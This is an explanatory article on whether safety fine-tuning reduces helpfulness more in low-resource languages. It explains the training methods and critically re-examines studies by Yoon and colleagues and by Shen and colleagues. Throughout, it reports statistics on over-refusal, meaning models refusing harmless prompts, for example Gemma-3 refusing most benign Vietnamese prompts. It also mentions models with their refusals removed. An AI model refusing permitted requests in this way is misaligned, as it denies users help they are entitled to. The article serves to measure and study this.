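# Why Safety Fine-Tuning Costs More Helpfulness in Low-Resource Languages

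## Safety fine-tuning, helpfulness and languages with little training text

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what comes next. Before developers release such a model as an assistant, they usually put it through safety fine-tuning, which is further training that teaches it to decline harmful requests. This tends to make the model somewhat less helpful on harmless requests too. Several studies find that the loss is larger in languages that were rare in the model's training text, but results vary, and in some model families the loss is smaller in those languages.

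### How a model learns to refuse

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that it more accurately predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, in an enormous body of text, mostly web pages. The resulting model can continue a text but does not reliably answer a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which at this stage was given the opening of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It named George W. Bush, then went on to Jeb Bush, John McCain and the calendar for 2009. In Lambert's view, pretraining sets most of a model's potential, at least where the later training is light, and the later stages draw that potential out. If a model saw little Khmer text in pretraining, the later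 stages have little ability in Khmer to draw out.

Supervised fine-tuning comes next. The model still learns to predict the next token, but the text now consists of prompts with good answers, and only the answers contribute to the loss. This teaches the model the question-and-answer format. For safety, the developer adds harmful prompts paired with refusals.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people or another model judge which of two answers to a prompt is better, and the developer trains a separate reward model to score the preferred answer higher. The language model then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model from moving too far from its starting point.

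Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of comparison but needs no separate reward model. Each training item holds a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer, and training minimises

loss = −log σ(β × (C − R))

where C is the change in the log-probability of the chosen answer since training began, R is the same quantity for the rejected answer, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant that governs how closely the model stays to its starting point. The loss falls whenever C pulls further ahead of R. Nothing in the formula obliges C to rise, and Lambert notes that in practice the probability of both answers often drops, the rejected one by more. What this does to behaviour outside the training data is not well understood.

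A safety example for supervised fine-tuning pairs a harmful prompt, such as a request for help forging a prescription, with an answer that declines. The version for preference training adds a third part, an answer that complies, which is marked as rejected. RefusEU, a dataset from *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026), contains more than 4,000 such triples in each of 12 European languages. A Llama model instructed to refuse wrote the refusals, and a copy of it with its refusals disabled wrote the unsafe answers.

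Safety examples make up a small part of the data a model is trained on after pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces the recipe of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The recipe uses 2.1 million examples for supervised fine-tuning and 150,000 pairs for DPO. Three safety datasets supply about 110,000 of the examples (about 5%) and about 27,000 of the pairs (about 18%).

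Helpfulness means how relevant, correct, fluent and complete a model's answers to harmless requests are. The most visible way to lose it is over-refusal, which means declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Lambert gives the example of an early chat model that refused to explain how to kill a Linux process and lectured the user about harming living beings. He cautions against blaming the training method alone, since the developer's data guidelines and the instructions given to a deployed model also shape such behaviour. Training data can encourage over-refusal. Every prompt in RefusEU is harmful and every chosen answer is a refusal, so training on it alone gives a model no examples of requests it should answer. Other datasets include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones to provide such examples. Helpfulness can also fall without any refusals, when answers become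 vaguer, less detailed or less accurate.

### Safety data outside English

Most safety data are in English. Krasnodębska and colleagues cite a survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were English only. In *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a systematic review of 50 studies, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) observe that most methods were designed for English and need large annotated datasets, which most other languages lack. The cheapest approach is to train refusal only in English and rely on cross-lingual transfer, in which behaviour learned in one language carries over to another.

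The usual alternative is machine translation. In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) used NLLB-1.3B, an open translation model, to translate the prompts and answers in HH-RLHF, an English collection of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. They merged the translations into one multilingual dataset and used it for both supervised fine-tuning and the reward model. Translation is attractive because it is fast, whereas recruiting native speakers for such sensitive work is slow and costly, as Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) point out in *How I Aligned Your Model*.

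Language models with good safety training often refuse to translate harmful text. *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation* (2025) describes a workaround in which a classifier picks out the unsafe samples, about 5% of the data, and Google's standard translation service, which does not refuse, translates them. A language model can translate the rest. The examples meant to teach refusal may therefore come from a different translator than the rest of the data. Neuwinger and colleagues replace the harmful words with neutral placeholders, have a model translate the resulting template, and then fill in the placeholders in the target language.

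Some datasets are built more carefully, mostly for larger languages. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) draws its training prompts from XSafety, a set of 2,800 queries in each of ten languages. Professionals proofread the machine translations in two rounds. The ten languages include Bengali and Hindi but none from sub-Saharan Africa. For RefusEU, Krasnodębska and colleagues translated only the instructions and seed examples, then used models to write the harmful prompts directly in each language and to generate the refusals.

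### What counts as a low-resource language

A low-resource language is one with little text in the pretraining data. Developers seldom publish the mixture of languages they train on, so researchers use a proxy. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) sorts 23 languages into three tiers by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for pretraining.

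| Tier | Share of Common Crawl | Languages |
|---|---|---|
| High-resource | above 1% | English, German, French, Spanish, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Russian, Chinese, Japanese |
| Medium-resource | 0.1% to 1% | Arabic, Korean, Thai, Greek, Hebrew, Hindi, Persian |
| Low-resource | below 0.1% | Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala, Yoruba |

The gaps between tiers are larger than the names suggest. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) reports that English was the main language of 40.58% of pages in a July 2026 crawl, Persian of 0.70% and Arabic of 0.65%. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, puts Khmer at 0.009%, about one seventieth of the Arabic share and less than one four-thousandth of the English one. These are shares of pages, not tokens, and they do not track numbers of speakers. Tagalog, for example, has only 0.010% because the Philippine internet is mostly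 in English.

Other studies classify languages differently. *M-GATE* puts Korean (0.84%) and Arabic in its top tier but Czech (1.15%) and Indonesian (1.10%) in its second, citing the leading laboratories' greater investment in Korean and Arabic. Krasnodębska and colleagues class Polish as low-resource, while Aziz and colleagues class it as high-resource. A result for "low-resource languages" may thus concern Polish in one study and Yoruba in another, although the two are very different cases for a model.

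### An existing gap is not a safety cost

An assistant may be less helpful in Yoruba than in English because it saw so little Yoruba text that it was already worse before safety fine-tuning. Safety fine-tuning may also have reduced its helpfulness more in Yoruba than in English. The safety cost in a language measures only the effect of safety fine-tuning. It is the helpfulness of a comparable model without safety fine-tuning minus the helpfulness of the model with it. The cost gap is the safety cost in that language minus the safety cost in English, and it can be negative.

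Suppose a judge scores helpfulness from 0 to 100 in English and two low-resource languages, before and after safety fine-tuning. The numbers are invented.

| | Before | After | Safety cost (points) | Share of the original score lost | Cost gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 80 | 74 | 6 | 7.5% | – |
| Language A | 50 | 42 | 8 | 16% | +2 |
| Language B | 40 | 36 | 4 | 10% | −2 |

In the finished model, Language A trails English by 32 points. It already trailed by 30 before safety fine-tuning, which added the other 2. Language B has the largest gap in the finished model, at 38 points, but it lost the fewest points in safety fine-tuning, and its gap with English shrank from 40. Someone who tested only the finished model could wrongly conclude that safety fine-tuning had hurt B the most.

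Measuring losses as proportions changes the order. Language B lost 10% of its original score and English lost 7.5%, so B lost more than English by this measure, although its cost gap in points is negative. Both measures are valid, since points measure the drop on a common scale and proportions measure it relative to the starting score. Proportions also depend on which score counts as zero ability. On a test with four options per question, guessing earns about 25, so a model that scores 40 has only about 15 points of real ability to lose. A study that reports only one of the two measures can therefore find or miss a penalty for low-resource languages partly because of the measure it chose.

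A language can start far behind English yet lose only slightly more from safety fine-tuning. Krasnodębska and colleagues took an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with its refusals disabled and gave it safety fine-tuning on the same number of examples in each of 12 languages. They tested it before and after on Global MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge that exists in many languages. The English score fell from 64.46 to 64.33 and the Lithuanian score from 40.90 to 40.36. Lithuanian was already 23.56 points behind before the training. It then lost 0.54 points while English lost 0.13, which widened the gap by 0.41. Lithuanian lost more both in points and as a share of its starting score, but Lambert reports that repeated runs of many current evaluations vary by a standard deviation of 0.25 to 1.5 points, so a difference this small in one language pair may be noise. A knowledge test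 also measures correctness at best, and leaves out fluency and completeness.

Separating the two quantities requires a second model for comparison. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) point out in *Who Pays More for Safety?* that most earlier multilingual safety evaluations did not have one, and they compare aligned models with unaligned counterparts.

### Why the cost might differ between languages

Researchers have proposed four possible reasons why safety fine-tuning reduces helpfulness more in low-resource languages. First, weak pretraining, which Shen and colleagues blamed for unsafe and irrelevant answers in these languages, may leave a model's command of a language so fragile that further training easily damages it. Second, all languages share a fixed set of parameters, so teaching refusal in one language may interfere with others. Third, clumsy translations and near-identical refusals in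 the safety data may teach the model stilted language and a stock reply. Fourth, the refusal threshold, the level of the model's internal harmfulness signal above which it refuses, may suit English prompts but not prompts in languages where that signal runs higher or lower.

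## How much helpfulness is lost, and in which languages

In August 2026 Yoon and colleagues published the most direct measurement so far of how much helpfulness is lost to safety fine-tuning in languages other than English. They compared four open models with copies that no longer refuse. The loss was much larger outside English in one model family, somewhat larger in another, about the same in a third and smaller in the fourth. These results are more mixed than the abstract's conclusion that "non-English users consistently bear a higher Safety Cost than English users".

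### What the comparison measures

The four models are Google's Gemma-3 27B, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B and Qwen3 32B, and Meta's Llama-3.3 70B (27B means 27 billion parameters). Yoon and colleagues chose the strongest model in each family because smaller models follow instructions badly in many languages, which would have distorted the comparison. They did not use the raw pretrained models as a baseline because those often fail to hold a coherent conversation. Models trained to be helpful without any safety data would make a better baseline, but the developers that have them keep them private.

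Ordinary requests rarely set off a model's safety behaviour, so the test prompts come from three benchmarks built to provoke over-refusal. XSTest uses wording that can be misread, such as figures of speech and words with two meanings. OR-Bench covers a wide range of sensitive topics, with prompts such as a question about how to test security cameras. OR-Bench-Hard contains the most borderline prompts, such as one asking how people made homemade explosives in past conflicts. The team drew 100 prompts from each benchmark and had GPT-4o translate all 300 into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. Some results also cover French and Ukrainian.

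Another model, GPT-5-mini, judged which answer in each pair was more useful, on a five-step scale with a tie in the middle. Its instructions were to ignore safety policy and not to reward refusals. It judged every pair twice, with the order swapped, because model judges can favour an answer for its position. The cost is the rate at which the copy without refusals wins, with a tie counting as half a win. If that copy won 30 of 100 comparisons, lost 40 and tied 30, the cost would be 45, ignoring the extra weight given to clear wins. A cost of 50 means neither model is preferred overall. The cost gap here is a difference between win rates, not between helpfulness scores.

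| Model | Cost in English | Average cost in the other five languages | Cost gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 27B | 17.5 | 36.8 | +19.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 28.4 | 39.4 | +10.9 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 50.1 | 50.7 | +0.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 57.4 | 47.1 | −10.3 |

The gaps are computed from unrounded figures. The Qwen3 row comes from runs with the model's step-by-step reasoning mode switched off.

The copy of Gemma-3 with its refusals removed won about twice as often outside English as in English, but it still lost most comparisons in every language. Removing refusals also damages a model slightly, so the copy is somewhat weaker than the original would have been without safety training. A win rate below 50% therefore probably doesn't mean that safety fine-tuning made the model more helpful. The win rates are hard to interpret on their own, but the differences between languages are more informative, provided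 the damage is about equal in each language. On the hardest prompts, the copy won 54.0% of comparisons in Vietnamese and 53.0% in Arabic, against 24.0% in English.

The gaps are reported without margins of error. As a rough guide, if scores on single prompts had a standard deviation of 40 points, an average over 300 prompts would have a standard error of about 2.3 points, and the standard error of the difference between two such averages would be about 3.3. By that estimate, the gaps for Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5 and the negative gap for Qwen3 are well away from zero, but the Llama-3.3 average of +0.6 is indistinguishable from no gap.

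### Refusals and thinner answers

On OR-Bench-Hard, most of the loss in helpfulness comes from refusals. Gemma-3 refused 22% of these harmless prompts in English, 33% in Korean, 46% in Arabic and 53% in Vietnamese, while its copy refused none. Qwen2.5 refused 12% in English and about 25% in Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Vietnamese.

On the other two benchmarks, however, refusals don't explain most of the extra helpfulness lost in Korean. On OR-Bench, Gemma-3 refused 6% of Korean prompts and 1% of English ones, but its helpfulness loss was 33.0 points in Korean and 7.5 in English. A 5-point difference in refusals cannot produce a 25.5-point difference in the win rate. On XSTest, Gemma-3 refused less often in Korean (11%) than in English (15%) but lost more helpfulness in Korean (38.2 points) than in English (21.0).

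Yoon and colleagues also looked at pairs in which both models had answered. They gave GPT-4.1 the judge's written explanations and had it label the reasons for each preference. The most common reasons were that the preferred answer was more usable, with concrete steps or examples, or more comprehensive. Accuracy and clear structure came next. The mix of reasons was similar in every language and model family, so the authors infer that safety fine-tuning predictably suppresses detail and precision in all of them.

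The labels alone don't support that inference. They classify the judge's reasons for preferring an answer, whichever model wrote it, so they describe what the judge rewards. The difference between answers can also be mild. On the security-camera question, Qwen2.5 gave ten sensible steps, including checks on power, night vision and stored recordings. Its copy gave fourteen, adding checks on camera movement and alarm integration and a reminder to write down the results. The judge slightly preferred the longer list, but nothing in the shorter one suggests that Qwen2.5 withheld anything for safety reasons.

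### Could the gap come from something else?

In English, the answers from Gemma-3's copy were typically about 0.71 times as long as the original's, while in the other languages the ratio was 0.94 to 1.07. The large Gemma-3 gap may therefore arise partly because the copy became terse in English and lost there, and only partly because the original did worse elsewhere. Yoon and colleagues recomputed the gaps using only pairs in which neither answer was more than about 1.5 times as long as the other, which kept 66% of the pairs.

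| Model | Cost gap, all pairs | Cost gap, answers of similar length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 27B | +19.3 | +13.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | +10.9 | +8.0 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | −10.3 | −5.9 |

After filtering, the positive gaps are roughly 30% smaller but still positive. The filter corrects for wordiness, but it also removes most pairs in which one model refused, because refusals are usually short. The second column therefore comes closer to measuring only the loss from less substantive answers. Users also encounter refusals, so the first column is the better estimate of how much helpfulness they lose.

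If removing refusals had simply made the copies behave differently in different languages, the gap should also appear on requests unrelated to safety. On 300 ordinary instructions in each language, Gemma-3's gap fell from +19.3 to +6.2 and Qwen2.5's from +10.9 to −0.1. This is the most persuasive of the controls because it ties most of the gap to prompts near the safety boundary, though it leaves about a third of the Gemma-3 gap unexplained. Chinese is an exception for Qwen2.5, with a gap of +7.1 on ordinary instructions and +5.6 on the over-refusal prompts, so nothing ties that gap to safety in particular. The published control covers only these two families.

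Yoon and colleagues also ran both versions of each model on P-MMEval, a multilingual collection of tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following, to see whether the copies had lost more ability in some languages than in others. Mostly they had not. Gemma-3's copy lost 2.5 points in English and 3.0 to 4.8 points in the other five languages. A copy that is weaker outside English should win less often there, so this would hide part of the gap. Qwen2.5's copy lost 2.5 points in English but only 0.3 to 1.4 elsewhere, which may have added a little to that family's gap.

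The judge is another possible source of error. One native speaker each of English, Korean and Chinese judged roughly 100 pairs without seeing its verdicts. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (1 is perfect, 0 is chance level), was 0.657 for English, 0.627 for Korean and 0.646 for Chinese. The judge and the annotator preferred opposite answers in only 20 of 292 cases, and most other disagreements were about whether to call a tie. A stronger judge, GPT-5.2, repeated part of the work on three of the families. The gap fell from 12.7 points to 10.5 for Korean and from 9.6 to 7.9 for Thai, but barely changed for Chinese. Translating the answers back into English before judging them changed the average win rate by less than one point.

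Poor translation of the prompts is unlikely to explain the gaps. Automatic quality scores were lowest for Chinese, the language with the smallest gaps in Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5, and native speakers rated the Korean and Chinese prompts above 4.3 out of 5 for naturalness.

Noisier comparisons outside English may explain part of the gap between languages. In three of the four model families, the cost is closer to 50 in other languages than in English, and in Llama-3.3 it is about 50 in every language. Anything that made comparisons noisier outside English, such as less consistent answers, would pull every win rate there towards 50. That alone would produce a large positive gap for Gemma-3, whose English cost is 17.5, a smaller one for Qwen2.5, none for Llama-3.3 and a negative one for Qwen3, which is the order the study found. Noise can't explain the whole pattern, because Gemma-3 refused more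 harmless prompts outside English, and the judge agreed with native speakers about as well in Korean and Chinese as in English. But it does make a difference in win rates a less direct measure of lost helpfulness than it seems.

### When a low cost means the safety training did not engage

Safety fine-tuning can reduce helpfulness only in languages where it changes the model's behaviour. If a model learns to refuse in English but this doesn't carry over to Somali, Somali speakers will get the same answers with or without safety fine-tuning, and the training won't protect them. The fine-tuned model's win rate against the original in Somali will be near 50%, and the difference in their helpfulness scores will be near zero.

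Models can refuse less often in low-resource languages than in English. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) tested four open models on 100 harmful prompts in both English and Somali. Llama-3.1 8B refused all of them in English and 7% in Somali. Aya-23 8B, which Cohere built for multilingual use, went from 83% to 5%, Qwen2.5 7B from 96% to 25%, and Gemma-2 9B from 100% to 60%. Unwarranted refusals can also disappear. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts in English, most of them about race or ethnicity, and none in Swahili. Swahili speakers got better service in this case, though apparently only because the English wording had triggered the refusals.

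Yoon and colleagues attribute Qwen3's negative gap to its safety mechanism failing to engage outside English, so they see the small loss of helpfulness as a sign of weaker protection rather than better calibration. Their own safety measurements only partly support this. On a multilingual set of 315 harmful prompts, Qwen3 gave unsafe answers 6.7% of the time in English and Thai, 7.0% in Arabic, 7.9% in Vietnamese, 10.2% in Korean and 3.5% in Chinese. Its copy without refusals gave unsafe answers 75% to 79% of the time in all six languages. The safety training therefore did engage in every language, and only in Korean was Qwen3 clearly less safe than in English.

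Qwen3 may treat borderline prompts differently across languages. With its reasoning mode on, it refused 17% of the English prompts in OR-Bench-Hard, 10% of the Thai ones and 9% of the Korean ones. Those prompts are harmless, so fewer refusals is better. In Thai, Qwen3 was as safe as in English on clearly harmful requests and refused fewer harmless ones, which seems a better balance than English speakers get. Whether a refusal threshold fitted to English could produce this pattern is a separate question. By contrast, "did not engage" fairly describes how Llama-3.1 8B responded in Somali.

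The study's claim that most non-English languages suffer a "double penalty" of weaker protection and greater loss of helpfulness holds in only nine of the twenty pairings of model and language, going by its published rates and gaps. In the six of those that involve Gemma-3 or Qwen2.5, the penalty is almost entirely lost helpfulness, since the safety benefit is only 1 to 2.5 points smaller than in English, or three to eight prompts out of 315. The shortfall is larger for Llama-3.3, at 3.8 points in Vietnamese, 4.1 in Arabic and 5.7 in Korean.

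### A matched training run

All the figures so far depend on copies whose refusals were removed after training. To check whether removing the refusals had created the gap, Yoon and colleagues trained two copies of the pretrained Qwen3 8B on the same 60,000 multilingual instruction examples, divided equally among the six languages. One copy also got 20,000 more of these examples, while the other got 20,000 English safety examples assembled by the recipe for Olmo 3. The team mixed each set of 20,000 into the rest of the training data rather than adding it as a later stage. The first copy therefore had no safety fine-tuning at any point.

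The safety cost was 57.9 in English and averaged 41.6 in the other languages, a gap of −16.4. The table shows this next to the earlier result for the released Qwen3 32B. Korean is missing because both 8B copies often produced broken Korean text, which made judging pointless. FalseReject also replaced OR-Bench as one of the three benchmarks.

| Language | Cost, trained Qwen3 8B pair | Cost, released Qwen3 32B and its copy |
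|---|---|---|
| English | 57.9 | 57.4 |
| Chinese | 41.5 | 55.6 |
| Vietnamese | 43.8 | 47.0 |
| Arabic | 41.4 | 44.1 |
| Thai | 39.5 | 45.0 |

English ranks highest under both methods, with every other language below it. The authors argue that the two methods would not be expected to agree if removing refusals introduced artefacts of its own, and they conclude that the gap is real. The methods give different results only for Chinese. The authors attribute this to the extra attention that Alibaba, a Chinese company, probably gave to Chinese when it aligned the released model, whereas their own run used no Chinese safety data.

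Independent evidence suggests that Chinese is a special case in this model. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) also studied Qwen3 32B. For each of 31 languages, they located the direction in the model's activations that separates its normal behaviour as an assistant from its behaviour when playing a role. The more web text a language has, the more closely its direction tends to match the English one. Chinese has plenty of text but matched English less well than any other high-resource language, and it showed the widest separation of all 31. They suggest that rules specific to Chinese, such as those on politically sensitive topics, may have shaped the assistant in that language. This fits the idea of special treatment, but it is not direct evidence about helpfulness.

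The matched run has limits, some of which the authors acknowledge. They had the resources to train only one family, Qwen3, where the gap is negative. The run therefore cannot confirm that safety fine-tuning reduces helpfulness more outside English. It shows that two methods give a gap of the same sign in Qwen3. Gemma-3 has the largest positive gap, but its copy also lost the most ability outside English, and nobody has trained a matched pair for it. A Qwen3 experiment would not reveal an artefact in the Gemma-3 result.

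The two trained copies also differ in more than whether they saw safety data. The copy with safety training got 20,000 English examples where the other got 20,000 spread over six languages, so it also saw less Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai. Its costs in those four languages are still all below 50, which means its answers won more often than they lost. The safety set may have improved helpfulness, as it includes material meant to prevent over-refusal, or the two sets may have contained answers of different quality or length. Yoon and colleagues' explanation is that the English safety data under-activated in other languages. This is plausible, given that all the safety data were in English, but it remains an inference because they report only the cost for this pair and not how often either copy complied with harmful requests.

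### Does the gap widen as resources shrink?

Yoon and colleagues write that the disparity grows as the resources available for a language decline. Their evidence is the absolute difference from English, averaged over the four model families, which doesn't show whether a language loses more or less helpfulness than English. If the loss is 12 points higher than in English in one family and 12 points lower in another, the average absolute difference is 12, but the average gap is zero.

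The average gap is +19.3 for the Gemma-3 family, +10.9 for Qwen2.5, +0.6 for Llama-3.3 and −10.3 for Qwen3. These four gaps average +5.1, but their absolute values average 10.3, because Qwen3's smaller helpfulness loss outside English then counts as a penalty of the same size. An absolute difference measures how unevenly a model treats languages, in either direction, so it cannot show that speakers of a given language lose more.

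With the signs kept, the gaps for single languages look like this.

| Language | Tier in the study | Gemma-3 | Qwen2.5 | Llama-3.3 | Qwen3 | Average with signs | Average without signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | High | +16.1 | +5.6 | −6.0 | −1.8 | +3.5 | 7.4 |
| Vietnamese | High | +20.1 | +11.6 | +1.8 | −10.4 | +5.8 | 11.0 |
| Arabic | Medium | +19.3 | +12.9 | +4.6 | −13.3 | +5.9 | 12.5 |
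| Korean | Medium | +20.1 | +12.2 | +3.8 | −13.6 | +5.6 | 12.4 |
| Thai | Low | +21.1 | +12.5 | −1.2 | −12.4 | +5.0 | 11.8 |

Chinese has the smallest average gap. The averages for the other four languages are within a point of one another, far less than the likely noise, and Thai, the only one in the low-resource tier, has the lowest of the four. Even when the signs of the gaps are ignored, most of the increase is between Chinese and Vietnamese, both of which the study counts as high-resource.

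Including French and Ukrainian, which the study also measured, makes the results slightly more favourable to the claim. Averaged over the three benchmarks, the published absolute differences rise from 9.9 points in the high tier to 12.9 in the medium tier and 15.3 in the low tier. When the signs are kept, the gap rises clearly across all three tiers only for Gemma-3, from +16.9 to +19.7 to +24.2 (Ukrainian +27.2, Thai +21.1). Qwen2.5's gap rises from +9.1 in the high tier to +12.5 in the medium tier, then stays nearly flat at +12.6 in the low tier. Llama-3.3's gaps are +2.0, +4.2 and +2.4, and its largest is +10.3 in French, a high-resource language. Qwen3 can't be included in this calculation because the fuller table lists different results for it (an English average of 41.3 where the earlier figure was 57.4), possibly from runs with the reasoning mode on.

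Gemma-3 shows some sign of a gradient, but it depends heavily on Ukrainian, and no gradient holds across all four families. In the two families with a positive gap, the sharper contrast is between English and all the other languages.

The study also covers too narrow a range of languages to test the claim properly. Its low tier contains only Thai and Ukrainian, which are medium-resource languages by the Common Crawl cut-offs that Aziz and colleagues use and in Yoo and colleagues' classification. The study includes no languages below those cut-offs, such as Yoruba, Khmer or Amharic, and even a firm trend from Chinese to Thai would be a weak guide to how much helpfulness safety fine-tuning removes in those languages.

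The little evidence on refusals in such languages is mixed. Somali and Swahili showed fewer refusals than English in the tests above. *HealMed* (2026), a medical benchmark, found a small difference in the opposite direction, with GPT-4o declining 2.0% of open-ended medical questions in Zulu and 1.5% in Swahili, but none in English. Overall refusal rates for the newer models in that test were 0.06% for GPT-5.4 and zero for Gemini-3-Flash. None of these studies tested a version of the model without safety fine-tuning, so none measured how much helpfulness that training removes.

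Measuring the loss in low-resource languages would take more than adding those languages to the same procedure. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of 33 papers that used model judges in multilingual work, warns that judges are especially inconsistent in low-resource languages and that researchers often lack human checks for them. Native speakers checked GPT-5-mini only in English, Korean and Chinese.

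The answers may also be too poor to compare. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on safe and unsafe prompts in ten African languages, including Yoruba, Amharic and Swahili. A model judge scored the linguistic quality of Llama 3.1 8B's answers at 8.4 out of 100, against 74.1 for its answers to the English versions. Even the much larger Gemma 4 31B scored 46.8, against 73.5 in English. The models often failed to help because their answers were garbled, incomplete or irrelevant, not because they refused. Azime and colleagues call this incidental non-assistance, and a crude count of refusals can include it. If both models in a pair answer a Yoruba question this badly, the judge has little basis for preferring either answer, and the win rate will be near 50 whatever effect safety fine-tuning had.

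## The explanation from weak pretraining

If weak pretraining is the cause, it largely determines the outcome in a low-resource language before safety fine-tuning begins. Each safety example adjusts the parameters to make refusal more likely for prompts that produce similar activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. In English, a request to forge a prescription and a request to renew one produce clearly different activations, so the adjustment mostly affects the harmful request. In a language that the model barely represents, the two requests may produce nearly the same activations, and the adjustment then affects both. The model learns to refuse based on the language itself or a few common words rather than on whether the request is harmful. If the developer adds harmless examples to prevent this, the two sets of examples adjust the parameters in opposing directions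 and may leave the model's behaviour roughly unchanged.

On this view, better safety fine-tuning can't help much because the model lacks knowledge of the language. General ability certainly depends on the amount of training text. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) tested several models on seven tasks in 14 African languages and found that performance followed the amount of data available and was weakest in Wolof. It is harder to establish that scarce text also determines how safety fine-tuning affects a model.

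### The experiment behind the view

The claim goes back to Shen and colleagues, who published it in January 2024 after experiments on Llama 2 7B. They compared five high-resource languages (English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French) with five low-resource ones (Hausa, Igbo, Urdu, Halh Mongolian and Kamba). They trained the base model with supervised fine-tuning on translated preference data, followed by RLHF. They also tested Meta's official chat version.

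For the test, they translated harmful prompts into each language, translated the answers back into English and had GPT-4 sort them into refusals, harmful answers, and irrelevant or nonsensical answers. The on-topic rate is the share of all answers that were either refusals or harmful. The harmful rate is the share of on-topic answers that were harmful.

| Model | Harmful rate, high-resource | Harmful rate, low-resource | On-topic rate, high-resource | On-topic rate, low-resource |
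|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base | 77.4% | 80.4% | 33.0% | 24.8% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 57.4% | 70.6% | 37.8% | 28.2% |
| After RLHF as well | 66.0% | 78.0% | 33.8% | 23.6% |
| Official chat model | 35.6% | 57.0% | 90.8% | 36.8% |

The paper reports drops in the harmful rate for high-resource languages that are all 3 points too large, apparently because it subtracts from the low-resource starting point of 80.4. For supervised fine-tuning, for example, it reports a drop of 23.0 points, but these figures give 20.0.

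The base model was about equally harmful in both groups of languages, so the gap opened during fine-tuning. Shen and colleagues had translated the same data into every language, and they argue that this rules out an imbalance in the fine-tuning data as the cause. Their strongest evidence comes from training in one language at a time. Supervised fine-tuning in English cut the harmful rate in English from 86% to 43%, but the same training in Kamba left the rate in Kamba almost unchanged, at 74% before and 75% after. They suggest that the cause may be the scarcity of such languages in pretraining. Bad Kamba translations of the training data would have had the same effect.

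The harmful rate leaves out irrelevant answers, which made up most answers in low-resource languages. Multiplying the two rates for each language and averaging the results gives the average outcome per 100 harmful prompts.

| Model | Languages | Irrelevant | Harmful | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | High-resource | 67.0 | 25.3 | 7.7 |
| Base | Low-resource | 75.2 | 19.9 | 4.9 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | High-resource | 62.2 | 21.8 | 16.0 |
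| After supervised fine-tuning | Low-resource | 71.8 | 19.9 | 8.3 |
| Official chat model | High-resource | 9.2 | 32.4 | 58.4 |
| Official chat model | Low-resource | 63.2 | 20.9 | 15.9 |

By this count, the official chat model gave more harmful answers in high-resource languages than in low-resource ones. The low-resource languages stand out for irrelevant answers. In 63 of 100 cases, the chat model neither refused nor complied. That fits the pretraining explanation better than the harmful rate does, since a model that can't understand a request in Igbo can't judge whether it is harmful.

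This evidence does not prove the explanation, though, because the official chat model was trained to follow instructions in general as well as to be safe, and Meta did not disclose which languages the safety data were in. If nearly all of Meta's data were in English, the on-topic rate would rise much more in English and the better-covered languages close to it than in Hausa, whatever caused the remaining shortfall. Shen and colleagues' training used only safety-related examples and barely changed the on-topic rate in either group.

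### Why a reward model at chance gives no useful signal

To find out why RLHF had done so little, Shen and colleagues tested their multilingual reward model on pairs of answers, one ethical and one harmful. Guessing would pick the ethical answer in 50% of pairs. The model scored it higher in 63.3% of pairs in the high-resource languages and 49.4% in the low-resource ones. Extra training data meant to improve the reward model raised these figures only to 65.9% and 49.9%.

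Suppose that a model either refuses a harmful Hausa prompt, with probability q, or complies with it. Reinforcement learning then changes its tendency to refuse in proportion to

q × (1 − q) × (score of the refusal − score of the compliant answer)

The first two factors affect only the size of the step. Its direction depends on the difference between the scores, so refusing becomes more likely if the reward model scores the refusal higher and less likely if it scores the compliant answer higher.

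If score differences are all the same size, a reward model that is right 63.3% of the time pushes towards refusal on 633 of 1,000 prompts and away from it on 367, a net 266 pushes in the right direction. At 49.4%, the counts are 494 and 506, which nearly cancel. Training still changes the model, but only towards other things the reward model scores highly, such as length or a stock phrase. In principle, this could make answers worse without making them safer.

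However, accuracy measures only which answer scored higher, not by how much. A reward model with 50% accuracy could still provide some useful signal if its margins were wider when it was right than when it was wrong.

A reward model at chance also does not fully explain why RLHF failed in this experiment. RLHF started from the supervised fine-tuned model and made it more harmful in both language groups. The harmful rate rose from 70.6% to 78.0% in low-resource languages and from 57.4% to 66.0% in high-resource ones, where the reward model's accuracy was 63.3%, clearly better than chance. Either that accuracy was too low to be useful or something else in the RLHF run went wrong.

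### Is the chance-level result independent?

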